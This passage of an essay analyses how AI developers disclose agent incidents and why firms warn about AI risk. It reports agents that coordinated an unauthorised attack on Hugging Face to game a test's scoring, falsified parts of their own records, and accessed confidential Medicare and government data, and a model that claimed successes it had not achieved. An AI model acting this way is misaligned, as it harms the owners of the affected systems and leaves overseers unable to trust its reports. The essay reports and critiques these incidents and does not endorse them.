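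An obvious objection to the comparison is that it treats people who disagree about AI policy as if they were lying. The three critics caution against a "one-dimensional view" of those who call for evidence-based policy, and acknowledge that these people often disagree with one another. But they also write of "conveniently hidden" ties, and close with a former tobacco researcher's remark that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Someone who sincerely thought SB 1047 premature would understandably take offence.

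Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the same history in a way that mostly avoids the objection. They focus on how money and access affect a body of research, and most of the mechanisms they describe don't require fraud, so the heart-drug scientists could all have been honest. On this view, pointing out that an author co-founded an AI company doesn't accuse the author of dishonesty, just as a judge who steps aside from a relative's case doesn't admit to being corrupt.

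The comparison with tobacco companies is also weak because AI developers, unlike tobacco companies, sometimes publicise the dangers of their own products. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) accepts much of the comparison and mentions a cynical explanation for this difference. Companies may stress how dangerous and difficult AI is to present themselves as the only people able to handle it, and so gain influence over their own regulation. If so, policymakers can't assume that someone who sounds alarmed about AI has nothing to gain.

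## How companies disclose attacks and agent incidents

A developer that reports an attack involving its own model may be partly to blame for it, and holds most of the records. It can also benefit from stressing how capable the model was or how quickly its staff responded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude against about 30 organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. In a third case, members of Congress accused OpenAI of failing to give timely notice after one of its agents accessed confidential data on an Australian government health portal.

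### The espionage report

Anthropic first suspected an attack in mid-September 2025 and published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports Anthropic's claims that the AI automated 80–90% of the operation and that the company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it.

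The public heard about the campaign two months after Anthropic detected it. Anthropic wrote that over the ten days after detection it closed the attackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and that the attackers had succeeded in only a small number of cases.

The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical attack, software takes 1,980 actions over 16 hours, and a person takes 20 actions over 4 hours. The software's share is 99% by number of actions and 80% by time. If the person chooses every target and decides what to steal, the software's share of those decisions is zero. In its blog post, Anthropic applied the figure to the whole campaign. In the full report, it made a narrower claim that is easier to believe and less frightening, applying the figure to "tactical" work and giving humans the strategic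 role.

Anthropic also reported evidence that made the attacks seem less dramatic. Claude had sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's blog post also overstated the attack's speed, saying at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a note explaining the change. Several requests per second is unremarkable for automated software. The visible correction was good practice, but Anthropic had had two months to prepare the post, and the error made the attack sound more extraordinary than it was.

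Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as the addresses of the servers used. Security companies routinely publish them so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not use the report to defend themselves or test Anthropic's claim about who was responsible.

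Fear of helping attackers is a weak reason for this omission, because indicators mostly help defenders. Anthropic may have had better reasons, such as an unfinished investigation or the need to protect victims' identities. It may also have had little to publish, since attackers who use common tools leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic could easily have explained any of these in a sentence or two. Later tests of Mythos Preview made largely automated attacks more plausible, but they involved a newer model and can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

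Politicians soon began drawing conclusions about regulation from Anthropic's report, although only Anthropic, and perhaps the authorities it had informed, could check its central claims. Senator Chris Murphy cited it in calling for AI rules to become an urgent national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had a conflict of interest too, because Meta had released many such models. The House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

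Anthropic's framing was also convenient for the company. It said the campaign confirmed its recent argument that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. The full report begins by calling Anthropic's safeguards "generally effective", and the title emphasises that Anthropic disrupted the operation. The facts would equally support a headline saying that Anthropic's product helped spies attack 30 organisations. Still, Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing fact that outsiders might never have discovered, when a company that cared only about its reputation could have closed the accounts and kept quiet.

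### Hugging Face spoke first

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the victim noticed it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

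*House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* (Becker's Hospital Review) and *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* (MeriTalk) give the dates of the companies' first statements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents begin attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
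| 29–31 July | Outside investigators make their first visit to OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| 10 August | House Democrats demand more information from both companies |
| 26 August | The outside investigators publish their report |

OpenAI's statement came ten days after the attack began, mostly because OpenAI was slow to detect the attack. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, members of Congress wrote that OpenAI had disclosed being unaware of the hack for roughly a week, so it seems to have told the public within a few days of finding out. The more serious failing is that OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability and did not notice that hundreds of its agents were hacking another company.

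Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Given the timing, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests more closely. If so, public disclosure had a benefit that a private message to Hugging Face would not have had.

In letters to Sam Altman of OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) and Amodei of Anthropic, members of Congress complained that the companies had not released the relevant logs, the detailed records of what the agents did. At the time of MeriTalk's report, neither chief executive had publicly responded. The companies had good reason not to publish everything, because the logs contained attack methods and victims' private data. But they could still let trusted outsiders read the logs, and OpenAI had already begun to do so.

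### Six days inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at the evaluator METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them as a METR contractor. OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back for two more. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days and gave them a fuller set. By the end they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the models' written reasoning.

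OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, as well as earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its infrastructure. OpenAI had discussed these other incidents in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, so outsiders had independently examined only part of what the company had described.

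METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth. That is a large sum, but the credits went into the investigation, and the investigators could hardly have read so much material without AI. METR's wish to be invited back is a more plausible source of a conflict of interest.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and removed some figures to protect intellectual property. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is useful because it comes from people who have seen the material that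 readers can't.

Readers still have to place considerable trust in the investigators' judgement. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

One reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI expanded the investigators' access twice in response to their complaints. Restrictions on which questions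 they could ask seem to have mattered more than restrictions on what they could read.

### Two accounts that are not independent

OpenAI published its own report in August. It drew partly on the outside investigation, so the two reports are not fully independent, and both could contain the same mistake because they share data. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

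According to MeriTalk's summary of OpenAI's July announcement, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems "before being detected and contained". In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply after many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, but they could not explain why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face may have contained the intrusion at about the same time, so both accounts could be true. But anyone who took the July wording to mean that OpenAI had caught and stopped its agents would have been misled.

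Even the raw evidence was imperfect. The agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts. A few of the agents' communications were missing from the data. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. An outsider with only OpenAI's summary could not have known about any of these problems.

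The investigators' later visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. At first they thought a term in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after the first two days, their account of who coordinated the agents might have been wrong.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that future investigators also establish whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could provide basic facts sooner. Its own report on Hugging Face was one of these narrower investigations.

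### "Escaped" models and human decisions

Developers, reporters and politicians often described the July incidents as models "escaping". This wording makes the models sound powerful and draws attention away from the people who set up the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told a House committee in December that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). People had designed the isolated environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs. Chilson opposes hurried new regulation, but Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat who favours new regulation, made much the same point when he said companies could not claim that their models were too strong to control if they left gaps in their own systems.

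Both are right that a disclosure should identify the human decisions behind an incident. "Our models escaped" and "we ran a hacking test without adequate monitoring" can describe the same event, but only the second shows what the company should change.

Outside investigators can also use dramatic language. One wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Ten members of Congress from both parties ended a letter in September with a similar sentence. They used the findings of the METR and Redwood investigation to argue that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Unlike Anthropic's espionage report, the outside report gave these legislators facts that did not come only from the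 company.

Public accounts could still confuse the facts. Johnson wrote in December that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked Hugging Face. This claim probably combines the two July disclosures, since Wijk and colleagues investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents and Anthropic had reported separate incidents.

### Late notice to Australia

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself, but an organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to tell it. Three House Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, raised such a case in a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. They wrote that an OpenAI agent had accessed confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June and that OpenAI had not given timely notice, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep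 etti*. The portal belongs to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Notifying the owner of a system late does more harm than publishing a blog post late. Until the owner knows about an intrusion, it can't fix the weakness, find out whose records were exposed or warn those people. A delay may also leave the owner unable to check the developer's account. If a portal keeps its access records for 60 days, an owner notified 10 days after an intrusion can compare the developer's report with those records, but one notified after 70 days has to rely on the developer's account of what the agent saw.

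A developer can notify the owner of an affected system before it knows why the agent misbehaved. The notice can give the time of access, the system affected, the data that may have been exposed and a contact at the company, with a warning that all of this is provisional. Sending it privately avoids revealing an unrepaired flaw to other attackers. The developer can publish an account once the owner has secured the system. Anthropic handled the espionage campaign sensibly in this respect, notifying victims within days and the public within two months, although its public report was thin.

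The three Democrats asked the companies to provide, by 2 October, a complete inventory of their models' attempts to access outside systems. They also mentioned unauthorised access to websites of the US Department of Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. An inventory would be more informative than announcements because it would show how many incidents the companies had not chosen to publicise.

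### The request for notice within 48 hours

Later in October three other House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to five companies, including Anthropic. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, they asked the companies to list by 11 November any known incidents in which a model had got out of control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. From then on, the companies were to notify the committees of any new incident within 48 hours of discovering it, or 24 hours if it involved critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. Pallone's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called these "misalignment & safety incidents".

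The request had no legal force. Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin were the senior Democrats on their committees, but their party was in the minority, so they could not compel an answer on their own. Companies could decide whether to respond and what counted as an incident.

The deadline would have affected the three cases very differently. In the espionage campaign, the committees would have heard in September 2025 instead of November, if the attackers' misuse of Claude counted as bypassing its safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, notice would have come perhaps a day or two sooner, because the deadline runs from discovery and OpenAI was unaware of the incident for most of the time. In the Australian case, notifying Congress would have done little for Medicare unless someone passed the notice on. There also needs to be a deadline for notifying the people who own the affected system.

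Short deadlines also produce false alarms. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 200 alarms in a month, and 4 of them are real incidents. Within 48 hours its staff can rule out 90% of the 196 false alarms, which leaves about 20. If the company reports everything it has not ruled out, the committees will receive

20 + 4 = 24 reports,

of which five in six are wrong. Officials might soon stop reading them. If the company instead waits until it is certain, it can postpone "discovery" for as long as it likes. A rule could avoid both problems by starting the clock when staff have good reason to suspect unauthorised access to someone else's system, and by letting the company withdraw or correct a report without penalty.

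At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Congress should require developers to report serious incidents to federal regulators. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fell short. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may be one example. Johnson notes that a conviction requires intent, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack.

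Criminal liability would give companies a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it could discourage companies from reporting incidents, because prosecutors might use a prompt, detailed notice as evidence. US aviation law offers a partial solution. The NTSB can demand evidence from airlines after a crash, but its accident reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect what a company tells investigators while still letting prosecutors and victims build a case from other evidence.

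## Company calls for regulation and a slower pace

The attack on Hugging Face changed what some AI executives asked of governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of three rival companies backed him. Critics replied that companies about to sell shares were using the call to advertise themselves. Outsiders can't observe executives' motives directly, but they can compare the companies' public statements with what they asked legislators to enact.

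### The warnings of 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. Its subject reached a much larger audience in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He called for a pause in development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without pausing training. He argued that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, which was making progress much faster. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind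 of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Donald Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

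On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’*. Moreno's letter cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Moreno complained that such comments don't tell Americans how the technology can defend them.

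Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than Altman had. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become until researchers can monitor them better. Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki suggested setting the limits partly by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. One calculates it from the model's average loss L, which is the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next:

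perplexity = e^L

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5, which means GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know which abilities. He proposed a limit until AI is safer, but he did not propose setting it at that range, and he gave no other number and no starting date.

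Perplexity is also an incomplete measure, because companies use different data and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model, so Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

On 30 November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlined a law that would, among other things, make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

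### How a warning could sell a product

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three cynical explanations for such warnings. The warnings might advertise the product's power, or they might distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as plagiarism and heavy water use. They might also help the companies achieve regulatory capture, because if AI is so dangerous, governments might trust only a few well-connected companies to build it.

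Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the case for the advertising version. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues roughly as follows, though the last step belongs to harsher critics:

1. AI companies need enormous investment, and their business model is still speculative.
2. Investors and customers will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology.
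3. A technology that could kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily powerful.
4. Warnings of extinction therefore help to sell AI.
5. The companies give the warnings in order to sell AI, so nobody should believe them.

Serazio stops at the fourth step. He writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risks can also be real. The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, since a warning can be profitable, sincere and true at once.

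The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because customers want more than power. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were powerful and also did things nobody had asked for, and a manager who had read about them might well keep them away from the company's email. Serazio's research on more than seventy AI commercials found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies apparently prefer not to mention extinction when they advertise to customers.

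Investors may react differently from customers, since they are betting on what AI could become. In his letter, Moreno makes the opposite assumption from Serazio. He could not understand how Anthropic can ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. According to his letter, investors were nonetheless discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion. That suggests the warnings had not scared investors away, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped. Once Anthropic's shares trade, researchers could check whether the price tends to rise or fall in the hours after a prominent warning.

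### Scott Alexander's replies

Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false". He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Some former employees have also been willing to give up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

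This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence for any particular warning, because an academic who sees a 10% chance of disaster at some point may not agree that agents could seize the internet within a year. It also doesn't show that the independent experts would support the laws the companies prefer.

Alexander also points out that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a written debate about superintelligence destroying humanity. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wanted governments to regulate it.

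These statements make it very hard to believe that the three men made up their fears to sell shares in 2026. But people still choose when to stress a long-held belief. Altman mocked Anthropic's warning about Mythos earlier that year, then agreed in September that the industry should slow down. The Hugging Face attack could explain the change, because it happened in between and OpenAI's own agents carried it out. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could also explain it, and a belief from 2015 doesn't show which mattered more.

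His last reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and events in 2026 support him. They suggest that a company that frightens the public to get favourable rules could easily end up with rules that hurt it. On 12 June, US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and the government did not lift the controls until 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

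That is a strong argument against a conspiracy, but it doesn't affect Serazio's claim, because a company can benefit from a warning without having planned to. So calling all the explanations clearly false goes too far. Honest people can draw attention away from other harms or ask for laws that happen to protect their employer.

### What an interested warning is worth

Sarah Shoker argues that extinction warnings distract institutions from existing harms such as military AI, which she says people already use to kill. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave this question open because they tested only individual readers. Whether officials should turn from existing harms to runaway AI depends on how likely runaway AI is, so critics who call the warnings a distraction still have to argue about the risk itself.

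A company's interest does reduce the value of its warning as evidence, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. The company would announce it with a probability of 90% if it were real, and 60% if it were not, because the announcement is good publicity either way. The odds that the danger is real rise from 1 in 4 to

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375,

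which is a probability of about 27%. An independent expert who would give the same warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not would raise the reader's estimate to about 43%. All these numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The company's warning is weak evidence, and a reader who ignored it completely would still believe in a 20% chance. People who dismiss a risk because a company profits from mentioning it are in effect treating the warning as evidence of safety, which would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones.

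A company's sincerity is also a poor reason to let it choose the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and opposes leaving the industry to regulate itself. If every company has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, a company that is three months ahead stays three months ahead. But it also can't use its best model to extend its lead during the wait, so it isn't entirely clear whether the rule would benefit the leader. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

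Agreements among competitors can also conflict with antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from keeping prices high by jointly limiting what they produce. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) offer advice on reducing this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

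### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given legislators an unpublished draft federal bill, which is the clearest test of the company's public position. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

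Anthropic said the bill represented *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework the company had published in June. The bill and the framework differ in important ways, and Amodei's November essay differs from both.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government may block or deter deployments that pose a significant catastrophic risk | A judge may do so, for an imminent risk above the thresholds | Government may block models it deems unsafe |
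| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law should be mainly a minimum that states can exceed |
| Speed of development | No limit | No limit | A waiting period, and safety standards to meet before going further |

The thresholds drew the angriest responses. Zeteo wrote that Anthropic thinks AI should be allowed to kill up to 50 people at a time. This misreads the bill, since the thresholds govern when the government may stop a model in advance and don't make any harm legal. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) more reasonably objects that the government could not step in over a smaller danger, or over AI-powered fraud at all.

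Anthropic's numbers resemble the language of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and had already appeared in a bipartisan House draft from June, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. In the House draft, they help define the catastrophic risks that a company's safety plan must cover. Anthropic instead used them as a condition for stopping a model and added the word "imminent". That sets a much higher bar, because a judge would have to find that the danger was close, whereas a safety plan can cover remote dangers.

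Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. That is far above the $1 billion threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a danger half a year away was not imminent. The government would have to wait until the swarm was nearly ready, unless the bill defines "imminent" broadly.

The list of dangers also leaves out automated AI research, which Anthropic's June framework included and which Amodei gave in September as his first reason for slowing down. Anthropic may have thought listing it was unnecessary, because the framework describes automated research as making the other dangers worse. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave another explanation in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the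 ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That is a fair excuse, since Anthropic gave the bill to legislators within weeks of the essay. Still, Amodei was telling the public that slowing down was urgent while his staff were showing Congress a bill that would not have slowed anyone down.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI defended the draft in part. He called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. That bill would give officials much more power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. Bullock thought that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has special reason to fear this because the Trump administration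 banned it from the Pentagon in February. Under the draft, a suspension like the one in June might have required a judge's order.

The policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Both readings fit the text, because a company in Anthropic's position would want a judge involved whether it was protecting the rule of law or itself.

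The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have some reason to be lenient.

### Which laws Anthropic would override

Anthropic has a record of defending state laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Amodei then called the proposed ten-year ban "too blunt" in the New York Times. The company's opposition annoyed White House officials and earned it no obvious commercial advantage. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic later backed SB 53 and similar transparency bills in New York and Illinois.

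The draft bill would override state and local rules on outside audits, disclosing risks to the public and reporting critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. SB 53 required companies to disclose risk analyses and report incidents within 15 days, so Anthropic was proposing to replace parts of a law it had supported a year earlier.

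Cimino argued in defence that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He argued that one national rule makes sense for matters such as incident reports, and noted that the draft still let states protect children and whistleblowers, and let victims sue under state common law. He also wrote that some members of Congress would not support any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. That may be true, but it is a better reason for accepting an override at the end of a negotiation than for offering one at the start, as Anthropic did.

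Cimino promised to revise the draft to give states a larger role. By the end of November, Amodei had written that federal law should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei may never have agreed with the draft. Either way, outsiders could object only because somebody gave the bill to Politico, and the legislators who received it privately had no critics' reports to read alongside it.

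### OpenAI's proposal and the political money

OpenAI's own federal proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's June framework, would also override state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI had specified the override in far more detail than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted the override first, states would lose their powers before the replacement federal system could work.

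Developers spend political money on different sides of AI regulation. In October 2025 Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* described an industry campaign to kill New York's RAISE Act, a bill Anthropic supported. Campaign Legal Center's estimate of over $180 million for the 2026 elections combines gifts from developers, executives and investors, including both donors who want strict rules and donors who want none. To learn what the money was for, one would have to sort the recipients by the bills and candidates they supported. Lobbying totals have the same limitation, since Anthropic's growing total would include any money spent lobbying on audits, whether for stricter or weaker ones.

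Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in one year lobbying in California for policies that favour building data centres. There is nothing improper about that, but the company's critics say warnings of extinction distract people from subjects such as the environmental effects of data centres.

### Do the rules keep newcomers out?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei's second essay. He argued that regulating only the largest developers, with their "armies of lawyers", would let them shape the law to suit themselves and shut out later entrants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

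Anthropic's framework would exempt most newcomers. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A typical start-up would pay nothing. The burden could still be uneven among the companies it covers. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year. For a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue, that is

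20 / 500 = 4% of revenue.

Moreno's letter puts Anthropic's valuation at about 42 times its revenue, which implies revenue of about $48 billion. The same $20 million would be 0.04% of that revenue. The newcomer's burden is a hundred times heavier, but 4% would seldom keep a company out of such a profitable market.

The most questionable parts of the October draft don't fit Le Pogam's account well either. A high bar for blocking models and weaker state laws would benefit every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals. These proposals look more like an ordinary company's attempt to get light regulation than an attempt to shut out competitors. Regulatory capture can also include seeking light regulation, since an industry may want a regulator mainly because it expects the regulator to be lenient.

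### Conduct that would count as evidence

Each cynical explanation predicts something about how a company will behave, so later conduct can support it or count against it.

| Explanation | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings peak before a share sale and fade afterwards; sales staff repeat them to customers | The company gives up revenue to reduce the danger, or publicises failures that make its models look unreliable |
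| Distraction | The company warns of extinction while resisting rules on present harms | It publishes its data on those harms and supports rules about them |
| Regulatory capture | It favours rules that burden rivals more than itself, or fights stricter rules on itself | It supports a bill stricter than its own draft |

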